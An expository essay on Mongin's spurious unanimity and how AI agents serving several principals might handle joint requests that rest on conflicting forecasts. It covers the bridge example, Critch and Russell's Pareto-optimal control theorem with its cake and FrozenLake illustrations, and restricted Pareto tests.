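# Whether an AI Acting for a Group Should Honor Unanimous Requests That Rest on Conflicting Forecasts

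## Agreement that rests on opposite forecasts

Spurious unanimity is agreement on a course of action among people whose reasons for it conflict. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, credit the phrase to the French philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin. He used it against the Pareto principle, one of the least disputed rules in economics, which says that if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group's choice should follow. Mongin doubted that the principle holds when people agree only because they expect opposite things to happen. His doubt is now relevant to AI systems because companies have begun to sell assistants and agents that take requests from several people at once. Such a system can receive a joint request from people who would disagree if they shared a forecast.

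*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) describes a small, poor country with old crafts, simple farming and a peaceful social life. Across the river is a fast-growing neighbor that has gained modern comforts at the expense of its traditions and environment. One camp in the poor country expects a bridge to bring in so many of the neighbor's products, people and techniques that the old way of life would end within a generation, and it welcomes this. The other camp treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to leave it unharmed, because it thinks the country is too small to interest the neighbor's businessmen. It expects only a little more convenience for poor people. An international organization will build the bridge as soon as the people agree, so they have no disagreement about cost. Both camps support the bridge, but Mongin argues that their agreement has no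 normative weight and that the organization should not use it to justify funding the bridge. He wrote the essay in 1997, and *Economics and Philosophy* published it almost unaltered, online in 2015 and in print in 2016.

### The bridge in numbers

If an AI system takes the organization's place, the people of the poor country are its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, and it serves them jointly. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for those whose instructions a model should give weight to and for whom it should act. The bridge also affects the neighbors across the river, and their interests may matter, but they are not principals because the system does not work for them.

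Mongin gave no figures for his two camps, so the ones below are invented to make each step easy to check. The camps are called the modernizers and the traditionalists here, and both are assumed to assign a value of 0 to life without the bridge.

| | Worth of transformation | Worth of mere convenience | Forecast chance of transformation | Expected utility of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernizers | 10 | 1 | 80% | 8.2 |
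| Traditionalists | −10 | 2 | 5% | 1.4 |

The numbers in the first two columns are utilities, which measure how much a person values a result. A forecast is the set of probabilities a person assigns to an action's possible results. There are only two results here, so 80% for transformation leaves 20% for convenience. Expected utility is the average of a person's utilities, weighted by that person's forecast. It is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 for the modernizers and 0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 2 = 1.4 for the traditionalists. Both figures exceed 0, so both camps want the bridge, and by the Pareto principle the AI system should favor it too.

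Only the comparison with 0 is meaningful, because each camp's scale has its own arbitrary unit. The values 8.2 and 1.4 do not show that the modernizers want the bridge about six times as much as the other camp.

With these utilities, the agreement depends on the traditionalists' forecast. They support the bridge only if they put the chance of transformation below one in six. If they came to share the modernizers' 80%, the bridge would be worth −7.6 to them and they would oppose it. The modernizers would support it even if they adopted the traditionalists' 5%, because it would still be worth 1.45 to them.

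Both camps sincerely want the bridge, and neither has made an error of reasoning. Mongin insists that their reasoning is sound because a unanimous wish would be too easy to dismiss if some of the people behind it were muddled. He attributes the problem to the members' different reasons for wanting the bridge, and calls unanimity genuine when they share their reasons as well as their preference.

### How two disagreements cancel

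The general pattern requires only two people, one uncertain event and two results. Let E be the event, for instance that the neighbor's firms take an interest in the poor country. Let c and c′ be the results, where the first person prefers c and the second prefers c′. The first person also thinks E is more likely than not, while the second thinks it is less likely than not.

Option *a* yields c if E happens and c′ if it does not. Option *b* yields the reverse. Writing P for a person's probabilities and U for that person's utilities, with i standing for person 1 or person 2, each of them prefers *a* to *b* when

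Pᵢ(E) × Uᵢ(c) + Pᵢ(not E) × Uᵢ(c′) > Pᵢ(E) × Uᵢ(c′) + Pᵢ(not E) × Uᵢ(c).

Moving everything to the left and collecting terms turns this into

[Pᵢ(E) − Pᵢ(not E)] × [Uᵢ(c) − Uᵢ(c′)] > 0.

Both brackets are positive for the first person and negative for the second, so their product is positive in each case, and both choose *a*. The disagreement over facts and the disagreement over values cancel out, and a record of choices alone would reveal neither.

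Mongin calls this the bridge example in algebraic language, but the two examples match only loosely. In the algebra, the two people would not agree under any shared forecast. If both gave E the same probability, other than one half, one would want *a* and the other *b*. In the numbered bridge example, they would still agree on any shared forecast below one in six. The cases differ in whether the modernizers would want a bridge that brought only convenience, which Mongin's story leaves open. Knowing which case it faces would help a system decide how much weight to give a unanimous request.

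*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives a purer example, in which a group must choose a voting rule before voting on an amendment. Some members favor the amendment and believe that more than two-thirds of the voters do too. The rest oppose it and believe that more than two-thirds of the voters oppose it. Everyone backs a proposal to decide by a two-thirds majority, because each camp expects to win. Unlike the bridge forecasts, which were both possible opinions about an uncertain future, these beliefs can't both be true, and a simple count would show which camp, if either, is right. Another obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of war, in which two sides agree to fight because both are confident of winning.

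Even a slight difference in forecasts can produce this kind of agreement. The algebra requires an event that one person considers more likely than not and the other considers less likely than not. Mongin shows that, in the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, such an event exists whenever two people's forecasts differ at all. In that theory, anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximizing expected utility, and people can divide events as finely as they like.

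Suppose one person puts the chance of a flood at 30% and another puts it at 25%, and both believe a spinner has a 30% chance of landing on red whether or not there is a flood. Let E be the event that there is a flood or, if there isn't, that the spinner lands on red. The first person's probability for E is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51, and the second's is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.475. They differ by only five percentage points about the flood, but the first thinks E is more likely than not and the second thinks the opposite. If they also rank some pair of results in opposite ways, there is an option that both will want for opposite reasons.

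Mongin concludes that there are infinitely many such cases. That result covers every option one could construct, including those that use spinners, so it doesn't show how many requests to a real assistant have this structure. It does mean that the problem can arise even when the members differ only slightly.

### The argument from reasons

Mongin's argument against counting such agreement is about an observer, such as a policymaker or moral judge, who must rank the options for the group. The argument starts from three claims.

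1. The observer should have reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option above the other.
2. The members' bare preferences are not such reasons.
3. The observer draws his reasons from the members' preferences and the members' own reasons for them, and from nothing else.

The last claim expresses what Mongin calls individualism. In his account, this means only that the observer is not creative, that is, he adds no ideals of his own about rural life or economic growth.

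Together, the second and third claims imply that the observer's reasons must be the members' reasons. When the members share their reasons, he can adopt them and endorse the common preference. In the bridge case, some members think transformation is likely and good, while others think it is unlikely and are glad of that. He cannot hold both sets of reasons, and the third claim leaves him without a principle for choosing between them. So the agreement does not oblige him to endorse the bridge.

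The argument depends mostly on the second claim, so an opponent should attack that claim. Mongin defends it by distinguishing preference from things that people confuse with it. He writes that he prefers a book to gymnastics, but it does not follow that he should read at the expense of exercise or that libraries should get more money. Nor does a taste gain authority when everyone shares it. Preference also differs from welfare, since a smoker can prefer to go on smoking while knowing that he would be better off if he stopped. Finally, Mongin distinguishes preference from political decision, and he accepts that a unanimous vote is legitimate. These examples will not persuade someone who thinks that what people want deserves respect in itself, whatever their grounds, so that person will not accept the argument.

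A second objection is that the two camps may share a reason after all, since each expects the bridge to serve what it cares about. Mongin admits that his diagnosis depends on how one defines a reason, but he replies that expected utility theory recognizes only probabilities and utilities, and the camps differ on both. Even if one could object that this ties his verdict to a particular theory, the supposedly shared reason is weak on any theory, because "it serves what I care about, as far as I can tell" does little more than restate a preference for the bridge. Anyone who accepts the second claim has already set bare preference aside, so the dispute is again about whether a preference can count on its own.

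Mongin thinks unanimity is just as spurious when people share a forecast but want opposite things from it. In a variant of his bridge story, everyone knows for certain that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and bring convenience to the poor. The "cynics" want the destruction and dislike the convenience, because better-off poor people will demand a say in politics. The "sentimentalists" want the convenience and regret the destruction. Each group cares more about the effect it likes than the one it dislikes, so both vote for the bridge. The two kinds of unanimity differ in a way that matters a great deal to a system that acts over time. When forecasts conflict, events after the bridge is built will count against one of them, but no event will show that the cynics or the sentimentalists were mistaken about what they want.

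Mongin sets a limit to his own conclusion. When unanimity is spurious, the observer loses one reason for building but gains none for leaving the river alone. He may still favor building, but Mongin adds that he is then siding with one camp's reasons rather than relying on the unanimity. In the invented numbers, a judge who combines the traditionalists' utilities with the modernizers' forecast gets −7.6 and refuses, while the other three combinations come out positive. The agreement cannot settle which combination to use. The same difficulty lies behind an impossibility theorem that Mongin published in 1995. According to the theorem, an observer who maximizes expected utility cannot honor every unanimous preference of people with differing forecasts without making one of them a dictator.

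### Systems that might receive such a request

Mongin's observer can finish without a verdict, but the builder must either put up the bridge or not. An AI system that serves a group is in the builder's position. Three kinds of system can face this problem, and they differ in what they can learn about the reasons behind a request.

The first is an assistant that a group shares. Fortune (2026) reported in June on Claude Tag, a version of Anthropic's Claude that works in a company's Slack channels, where everyone can see what it is doing and steer it. According to Vesti.bg's *Google показа AI агент, който да помага на семейството*, a Bulgarian news report, Google Labs is extending its experimental agent CC to groups of up to six people, for whom it can keep a family calendar, fill in consent forms and plan the week's meals. SpaceXSI offers a bot that a whole team uses while each person's conversations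 with it remain private (*Team Bots*, 2026). Two colleagues can therefore give the bot opposite reasons for the same request without hearing each other's. OpenAI, however, began winding down group chats in ChatGPT in July 2026.

An autonomous agent acts for its principals, often out of their sight. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives examples of agents that dispute bills by telephone, negotiate with a supplier for a company, or respond to interested buyers for a firm's founder. If that firm had two founders, both might tell the agent to pursue a sale, one because she expects the buyer to close down a product she has come to regret, and the other because he expects the buyer to keep it going. The agent may work on the deal for months and learn things that support one founder's forecast and not the other's.

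Agreement can rest on opposite forecasts even when a system combines individual ratings without dealing with a group. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people rate a model's answers, developers train a reward model to predict the ratings, and the chatbot then learns to score well on it. Two raters may both favor a piece of bold advice, one because she thinks readers will follow it, the other because he is sure none of them will. The rating form records their ratings but not their forecasts.

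Current research on assistants with several principals mostly concerns open conflict. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on tasks where users of different rank gave compatible or conflicting instructions. Nearly all the models did worse under conflict. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed instructions correctly 86% of the time when they were consistent and 62% when they conflicted, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. The bridge request would belong with the easier, consistent instructions because it appears to contain no conflict.

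The mathematical model by Yang and colleagues has the same gap. The assistant picks the permitted action with the highest weighted sum of the users' utilities, and that sum has no separate term for what each user expects to happen. With utilities of 8.2 and 1.4, the sum is positive under any weights that are not all zero, so the assistant builds. However, Yang and colleagues set out to test obedience to explicit rules about rank and privacy, and they leave the general problem of combining preferences to later work.

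### Carry out, question, override

A system has three options in the bridge case. It can carry out the request because the members asked for it and the choice is theirs. Anthropic's guidance for Claude leans this way in ordinary cases with a single user. Claude may voice concerns about a decision within the user's "own life and purview", but should then respect the decision. That phrase doesn't fit a group well, because each camp's agreement also affects the other camp.

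The AI can question the request before acting. In the example, it would tell the traditionalists that their fellow citizens put the chance of transformation at 80%, tell the modernizers that the others put it at 5%, and ask whether everyone still wants the bridge. Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, but the bridge request is clear, so the reason to ask has to be the conflict behind it. Asking also takes time, discloses each camp's forecast to the other, and may dissolve an agreement that both sides were glad to have.

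The system can also override the request, by refusing to build or by choosing something that nobody asked for. The limit of Mongin's argument matters most here. If the system leaves the river unbridged because the unanimity is spurious, it draws a conclusion that his argument does not support, and it gives both camps 0 when each expected more. To justify refusing, it would need its own forecast or a view about whose utilities should count, either of which goes beyond what the two camps agreed on.

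## What an agent does if it honors every unanimous preference

The bridge builder decides once, but the agent selling a firm for its two founders keeps deciding as evidence comes in. Suppose it never follows a plan when both founders would have preferred a different one. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that, over time, the agent must then work more for whichever founder predicted its observations better, and less for the other. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a shorter version of the proof, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes how a small agent of this kind behaved. The three researchers had in mind AI systems that families, companies or states might own together.

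### One agent and two models

The two principals, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the agent's task. Each model includes the possible states of the world, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, how likely each observation is in each state, and a utility for every complete course of events. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process because the agent sees its observations but not the state itself.

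The two models must have the same possible actions, observations and number of steps, so that a plan written for one can run in the other. They may differ in everything else. For example, Alice may think a buyer usually keeps the firms it acquires, while Bob thinks it usually closes them.

A policy specifies what the agent does next after every possible history of observations and actions, though it may leave some choices to chance. Alice and Bob can each use their own model to calculate how much utility to expect from a policy. The policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one of these expected utilities without lowering the other. Honoring every unanimous preference amounts to following a Pareto-optimal policy, provided that Alice and Bob compare whole policies before the agent starts. Halfway through, they may want quite different things, but the agent continues with the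 policy that suited them at the outset.

### The cake

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that must either split a cake between Alice and Bob or give all of it to one of them. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks.

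| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total utility, whatever the color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake evenly | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Red: all to Alice. Green: all to Bob | 27 | 27 | 30 |
| Red: all to Bob. Green: all to Alice | 3 | 3 | 30 |

The plan in the middle row is a bet, and both prefer it to the split because each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Their disagreements over facts and values cancel out, following the same two-person pattern as in the bridge example.

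Once the robot sees the cake, though, one of them has 30 and the other has nothing, whereas a split would have given them 40 in total. Adding their utilities assumes that the two scales are comparable, as the example suggests by using the same numbers for both. Even without adding utilities, the bet looks doubtful, because it beats the split for Alice only if the chance of red is above two-thirds and for Bob only if it is below one-third. No single forecast makes it a good plan for both of them, and some restricted Pareto principles reject bets for this reason. The numbered bridge was a milder case, since some shared forecasts made it a good plan for both camps.

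Critch and Russell compare the arrangement to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year would not otherwise affect anything they do, but once they have bet, it determines who gets the money. Similarly, a color that neither Alice nor Bob cares about determines who eats.

### The theorem and its proof

Critch and Russell's Pareto-optimal control theorem describes every policy of this kind. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights, w₁ for Alice and w₂ for Bob, such that after every history the agent takes the action that maximizes

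w₁ × P₁(observations | actions) × EU₁ + w₂ × P₂(observations | actions) × EU₂.

The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. P₁(observations | actions) is the probability that Alice's model assigned to everything the agent has observed so far, given the agent's actions. Because the actions are taken as given, neither person gets credit for predicting them. EU₁ is the utility Alice would expect, using her model updated on those observations, if the agent took the action and then followed the policy. P₂ and EU₂ are the same quantities for Bob.

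The proof reduces the problem of serving two owners to that of serving one. Each policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. The agent can also toss a weighted coin at the outset to choose between two policies, so every point on the line segment between them is available. The points therefore fill a convex polygon. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper-right edge, and each one maximizes w₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility) for some weights w₁ and w₂.

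For any policy, the weighted sum above equals the expected utility of an imaginary owner who does not know which of two worlds she lives in. Before the agent starts, someone tosses a hidden coin that lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice's model describes and the owner wants what Alice wants. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob's model describes and she wants what Bob wants. So a policy is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob when it is the best policy for this owner.

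The best policy for a single owner is standard. After each history, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has learned, including about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is now proportional to w₁ × P₁(observations | actions), and the probability of tails to w₂ × P₂(observations | actions). Multiplying each expression by the expected utility for that outcome gives the theorem's formula.

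The equivalence can fail when either weight is zero. If Bob's is zero, for example, the formula also allows policies that miss chances to help him without making Alice worse off. When both weights are positive, it selects only Pareto-optimal policies.

The imaginary coin explains why the agent treats evidence for Alice's forecast as if it were evidence for her values, although neither she nor Bob would reason that way. Evidence that Alice is right about the world raises the probability that the coin landed heads, and heads is also the side on which her wishes count. Critch speculates that people who feel they have found the answer to a moral question by observing the world may be doing something similar.

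An agent that honors every unanimous preference must judge how well an action serves Alice by Alice's forecast and how well it serves Bob by Bob's. It must also multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what happened.

With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. The robot gives it to Alice, as the bet requires. If Alice had instead started with 0.1 and Bob with 0.9, a red cake would bring both weights to 0.09, so the robot would split it, and it would give a green one entirely to Bob. That policy is also Pareto-optimal, with Alice expecting 18 and Bob expecting 29.

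The theorem specifies how the weights change but not their starting values. A robot that gives Alice a starting weight of zero, and so ignores her, still satisfies it. Critch therefore calls Pareto optimality a desirable but insufficient condition for a fair bargain between two parties.

### How far the priorities move

Small disagreements compound. Suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal weights and that the agent makes one of two observations each day. Each day, Alice gives a probability of 0.6 to the observation that occurs, and Bob gives it 0.4, so the ratio of her weight to his is multiplied by 1.5. The agent gives a whole cake to one owner only when the ratio is above 2 to 1, so after one day it would still split a cake. After two days the ratio is 2.25 to 1, and Alice gets the whole cake. After ten days it is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

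Alice can gain a large advantage without a lucky run of ten. If 60 days out of 100 go the way she thought likelier and 40 go the way Bob thought likelier, the opposing days cancel, leaving her 20 ahead, and the ratio is about 3,300 to 1. If the split is 55 to 45, the ratio is 58 to 1, the same as after a run of ten, even though she overestimated the chance of the more common observation by five percentage points. The agent favors the better of the two forecasts, which may still be poor.

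A single observation can also reduce a principal's weight to zero. This happens to Bob if the agent observes something he had given a probability of zero. Accurate forecasts afterward cannot restore his weight, because each update multiplies the existing weight.

The bridge example shows how harsh the shift can be. Suppose that the agent runs the bridge and can limit traffic. If the neighbor's firms arrive and the old way of life starts to break up, the modernizers' weight grows sixteenfold relative to the traditionalists', because the modernizers had given this outcome an 80% chance and the traditionalists 5%. The traditionalists now urgently want limits on traffic, but the agent gives their wishes much less weight than before. If little changes, the ratio moves by a factor of 4.75 in the traditionalists' favor, when they have little to ask for. Both camps could find this arrangement attractive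 beforehand because each expected the weights to shift in its favor.

### Why no fixed weighting does the same

A simpler design would keep each principal's weight constant. After looking at the cake, the robot would maximize r × (Alice's expected utility) + (1 − r) × (Bob's expected utility) for some fixed r. Critch and Russell prove that no value of r reproduces the bet, and that every value leaves at least one principal expecting less than 27.

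The cake's color doesn't affect what a slice is worth, so once the robot has seen the cake, it compares 30r for giving it all to Alice, 20 for splitting it and 30 × (1 − r) for giving it all to Bob. If r is below one-third, Bob always gets the cake and Alice expects 0. If r is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake and both expect 20. If r is exactly one-third, splitting ties with giving everything to Bob. The robot could use the color to break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half the cake, so she cannot expect more than 20. By the same reasoning, Bob cannot expect more than 20 if r is above one-half.

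If Alice and Bob share a model, P₁ and P₂ are equal after every history, so the common factor drops out and the agent maximizes w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ with constant weights. This is the economist John Harsanyi's formula, and his theorem on combining people's preferences assumes that they agree on the probabilities.

Yang and colleagues model an assistant that maximizes a weighted sum of its users' utilities, so it also has Harsanyi's form. If the users' forecasts differ, it will sometimes choose a plan even though all of them prefer the same alternative. Whether that is a defect depends on whether such preferences deserve respect, which Mongin disputes.

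Mongin's impossibility theorem is compatible with Critch's result because the theorem applies to an observer with one forecast about the world and one set of utilities for results. Critch's agent instead uses Alice's forecast for Alice's interests and Bob's for Bob's, and its utilities for results depend on a coin that exists only in the proof.

Recent work on agents with several principals mostly leaves out forecasts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, presents the problem as one of conflicting interests among developers, operators and users. The closest work is *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026), in which the principals share a model of the world but differ in patience.

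In their example, Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. For $1 million each, they can expand it and earn $6 million a year thereafter. Alice values a dollar next year at two-thirds of a dollar this year, while Bob values it at one-third. Alice would expand at once, and Bob would never expand. Waiting two years and then expanding gives the highest total for the two of them.

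Here too, an agent needs a memory to do best for its principals, and one principal's wishes come to dominate, but for a different reason. Alice discounts the future less than Bob, so her share of what is at stake doubles relative to his every year, whatever the agent observes. This shift doesn't reward accurate predictions, and nobody can regret it as a lost bet. Bahmani and colleagues also show that an agent can compute such plans efficiently. The theorem about conflicting forecasts seems to have had no comparable extension in 2025 or 2026.

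### The agent on the frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the theory in FrozenLake, a standard practice environment in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid toward a goal. In their version, Principal 1 wants the agent to reach a goal marked 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach a goal marked 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that one move in five takes the agent to a neighboring square it did not intend.

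The researchers computed the agent's policy in advance, using 331 sample points to approximate the best action for each possible division of weight between the two principals. They then ran the policy on ice that was not slippery. The agent set off toward goal 2, in the top-right corner. After eight successful moves in a row, it turned downward and went to goal 1.

The turn happened because principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold. Principal 1 had given the eight successes a probability of 1, while principal 2 had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. Principal 2 had no reason to be surprised by any single move, having also thought each success the most likely outcome. Principal 1 gained weight because it had been more confident of those successes.

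The agent's first move failed on slippery ice. Principal 1 had forecast that the move could not fail, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also asked how the losing principal would judge the agent along the way, since a principal who sees the bet going wrong may want to end the arrangement. From each position on the two routes, they ran 100 simulations using the loser's model of the world and averaged the reward. On the firm ice, principal 2's expectations stayed high until the ninth frame and then dropped sharply. On the slippery ice, principal 1 could see after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1.

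The experiment tested the computation in one small grid with two routes, where it behaved as the proof predicts. The experiment provides no evidence about how people would react to such an agent. NeurIPS (2018) accepted the paper and published the reviewers' comments with it. Two of the three reviewers complained that the experiment covered too little. One added that "reinforcement learning" was the wrong name because an agent that works from models it already has is planning, not learning by trial and error.

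### The case for building it anyway

The argument for such an agent starts with a group's choice between building one AI system together and building separate ones. Two nations that cannot agree on what a powerful joint system should do may each build their own and then race, leaving less time to make either system safe. Critch and Russell write that preventing this was Critch's main reason for the research. They expect the same choice in ordinary life, where an office team could share one assistant or a family could share its robots if the shared version were attractive enough to replace separate ones.

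Honoring unanimous preferences makes sharing more attractive. Suppose Alice could get a cake arrangement of her own worth 25 to her. She would leave if offered an even split, which is worth 20 to her, but stay for the bet, which is worth 27 by her own forecast. Bob is just as pleased with the bet. In a December 2020 interview with podcast host Daniel Filan, Critch said that nobody knows exactly how good the other party's outside option is, so any improvement left unmade raises the risk that someone leaves for no good reason.

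In that interview, Critch also said he did not regard the theorem as a recommendation. He called the paper "not normative" and described its result as partly negative, because it shows what people get if they pursue cooperation and neglect fairness.

Critch used the interview itself as an example. Suppose he agrees to record with certain software because he assumes it protects his privacy, while Filan knows it does not. Both are happy with the plan, and Critch later suffers for his false belief. A Pareto-optimal agent would settle a small bet like this at every step for as long as it ran, and the principal with the worse forecasts would keep losing influence. When Filan asked how the research might do harm, Critch answered that someone might take the formula and simply run it. People would sign up because the arrangement looked excellent by their own forecasts, and those whose forecasts were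 wrong would lose badly.

Filan replied that people already accept institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market, and that an investor who knows little can buy the whole market through an index fund. Critch pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests as a sign that many people do not accept the stock market, and said that it concentrates resources in institutions that predict it well.

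A cautious principal could avoid betting on her own forecast, much as an investor can buy an index fund instead of picking stocks. If Alice does not trust her forecast, she can report Bob's as her own, and then the weights never move and the robot splits the cake. But she has to know that her forecast is untrustworthy, and Critch worries about people who do not know this about their own forecasts.

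The argument from shared ownership also has a weakness that appears after the agreement is made. Alice stays in the arrangement because of the bet, and would leave if offered a split instead. But if the cake turns out to be green, she gets nothing, which makes her outside option of 25 more attractive. Critch and Russell grant that their approach works only if the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that people would sign the contract at all, since they often choose a fairer deal over a Pareto-optimal one that favors somebody else.

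So the theorem supports shared ownership best where leaving is impossible or very difficult, which is also where the side that forecasts badly stands to lose the most. Critch and Russell suggest that making the bets explicit might produce contracts that both sides find more attractive. Explicit terms would also give each side a chance to notice what it was betting on.

### What the principals have to know

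The proof assumes that Alice and Bob know the agent's policy and each other's forecasts when they create it. Each also knows that the other knows, and so on. Critch and Russell call the assumption about forecasts critical. Under it, Alice has heard that Bob is 90% sure of green, has considered whether he might know something she doesn't, and is still 90% sure of red.

In the interview, Filan asked whether such people are being reasonable. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Critch answered that real people do not start from the same probabilities, because they differ in genes, culture and education. He also doubted that they ever fully know what they disagree about. In his experience, two people who talk for longer always find some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information behind an apparent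 disagreement.

That second answer is a problem for his own theorem, which requires the same mutual knowledge. If further conversation always uncovers something, principals usually stop talking too early, and the agent will settle bets they would have called off. Critch acknowledged that the paper leaves out information sharing and hoped that others would design ways for the owners of powerful systems to share what they know. His 2017 paper suggests a trade in which Alice accepts a lower weight in exchange for information that Bob has and she lacks.

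The agent also needs people's forecasts, which they may have reason to misstate. In the cake example, the reweighting can reward a false report, although one reviewer thought it would discourage cheating because it favors the principal whose model fits the observations. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights, Bob honestly reports 90% for green, and Alice, who is 90% sure of red, reports only 50%. If the cake is red, her weight is five times Bob's and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.5 to his 0.9, close enough for the robot to split the cake. By her real forecast she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, more than the 27 she expects if she is honest. By his own forecast, Bob now expects 18. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems a satisfactory method must solve, along with learning people's forecasts and utilities.

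The theorem covers an agent that its principals set up and then leave alone. Critch and Russell note that principals usually go on influencing the agent, and they leave that case to later work. An assistant in an office or a family falls under that case, because the people it works for can change their instructions whenever they dislike the way things are going.

The team bot with private conversations is still further from meeting the theorem's conditions. Even if it could work out that two colleagues would each expect to gain from a plan that amounts to a bet, neither has agreed to bet, because neither knows that they disagree.

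## Tests for which unanimous requests should count

Critch's agent can honor every unanimous preference because it applies each principal's own forecast to that principal's interests. Mongin's 1995 theorem shows that a system with one forecast and one set of utilities cannot do this unless one member is its dictator. Otherwise it has to disregard some unanimous requests, and economists have proposed several tests for deciding which. All of these tests exclude the cake bet, but they give different results for the bridge.

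### Why one forecast cannot serve everyone

If the members' forecasts and values differ enough, an observer who follows the Pareto principle must adopt either one member's forecast or one member's utilities. Mongin treats these as two kinds of dictatorship. For such a group, no observer can satisfy a stronger Pareto principle that also requires preferring an option when one member prefers it and the others are indifferent.

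The proof applies the Pareto principle first to a genuine agreement and then to a spurious one. Suppose a group has two members, Alice and Bob, who both want to win a prize. If both think event A is likelier than event B, both would rather win the prize if A happens than if B happens. The observer must then prefer this too, so he must also think A is likelier than B. If he goes along with every agreement of this kind, his forecast must be a weighted average of theirs.

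Now suppose Alice prefers result c to c′, Bob prefers c′ to c, and the observer weights their forecasts equally. Consider two events.

| | Alice's forecast | Bob's forecast | Observer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event E | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Event F | 60% | 30% | 45% |

Because their two disagreements cancel out, Alice and Bob both prefer "c if E happens, c′ if not" to its reverse, and "c if F happens, c′ if not" to its reverse. The observer thinks E is more likely than not and F less likely than not, so whatever his values, he disagrees with Alice and Bob about at least one of these plans. If he prefers c, he rejects the plan that depends on F. If he prefers c′, he rejects the plan that depends on E. If he is indifferent between c and c′, he has no preference about either plan.

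Unequal weights do not help. An observer who gives 90% of the weight to Alice's forecast puts both E and F above one half, but he puts an event that Alice rates at 51% and Bob at 30% at 48.9%. In Savage's theory, events like this exist whenever two forecasts differ, unless the observer gives one person all the weight. If he adopts Alice's forecast, he has to prefer c and side with her on every other pair of results that she and Bob rank oppositely.

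One can avoid the contradiction by giving up either the observer's single forecast and single set of utilities, as Critch does, or the Pareto principle. According to Mongin, most writers drop the principle. But the contradiction arises only because the principle covers spurious agreements as well as genuine ones. An observer who ignores the plans that depend on E and F can average the members' forecasts and utilities without contradiction. This motivates a restricted Pareto principle, which counts unanimous preferences only when they pass a test.

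### Agreement on the odds

Mongin proposes the strictest test. To apply it, the observer needs to know how each member ranks the relevant events by probability and the possible results by utility. If the members agree on both rankings, he must honor their common preference; otherwise he need not. This "same rankings" test blocks the proof above, and an observer who follows it need not copy any member. Mongin still rejects it, because it commits the observer to every unanimous judgment of probability, and such judgments can mislead him when each member has private information.

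A less demanding test depends only on people's forecasts, not on their values. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) introduces it with two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he wants to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five in six. Both do, although at least one of them must be badly wrong about his chances.

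To apply this "shared odds" test, the observer checks whether the members' forecasts all give the same probability to each possible result of the options. If so, he must respect the members' agreement; otherwise, the test does not require him to. The formal condition covers only indifference. If all the members are indifferent between two options with shared odds, the observer must be too.

That modest condition holds exactly when the observer's forecast is a linear combination of the members' forecasts and his utilities are a linear combination of theirs. The proof starts with an event that everyone gives a 50% chance. Nobody then cares whether a good result comes if the event happens and a bad one if it doesn't, or the other way round. The observer can't care either, so he must also give the event a 50% chance. The rest of his forecast follows from such cases. The theorem still allows him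 to give one person all the weight, and ruling out negative weights takes further conditions.

Because the observer now has a forecast and utilities, he can decide cases in which the members' agreement does not count. With equal weights, he puts the chance that the bridge transforms the poor country at 42.5%. He values transformation at 0 and mere convenience at 1.5, so the bridge is worth about 0.86 to him and he builds it. In the cake example, he thinks red and green are equally likely. Giving the whole cake to one person is worth 15 and splitting it is worth 20, so he splits it, although Alice and Bob both prefer to bet. In 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a similar case, in which experts all favor one option but their averaged forecasts and utilities favor another, and he thought the averages were right.

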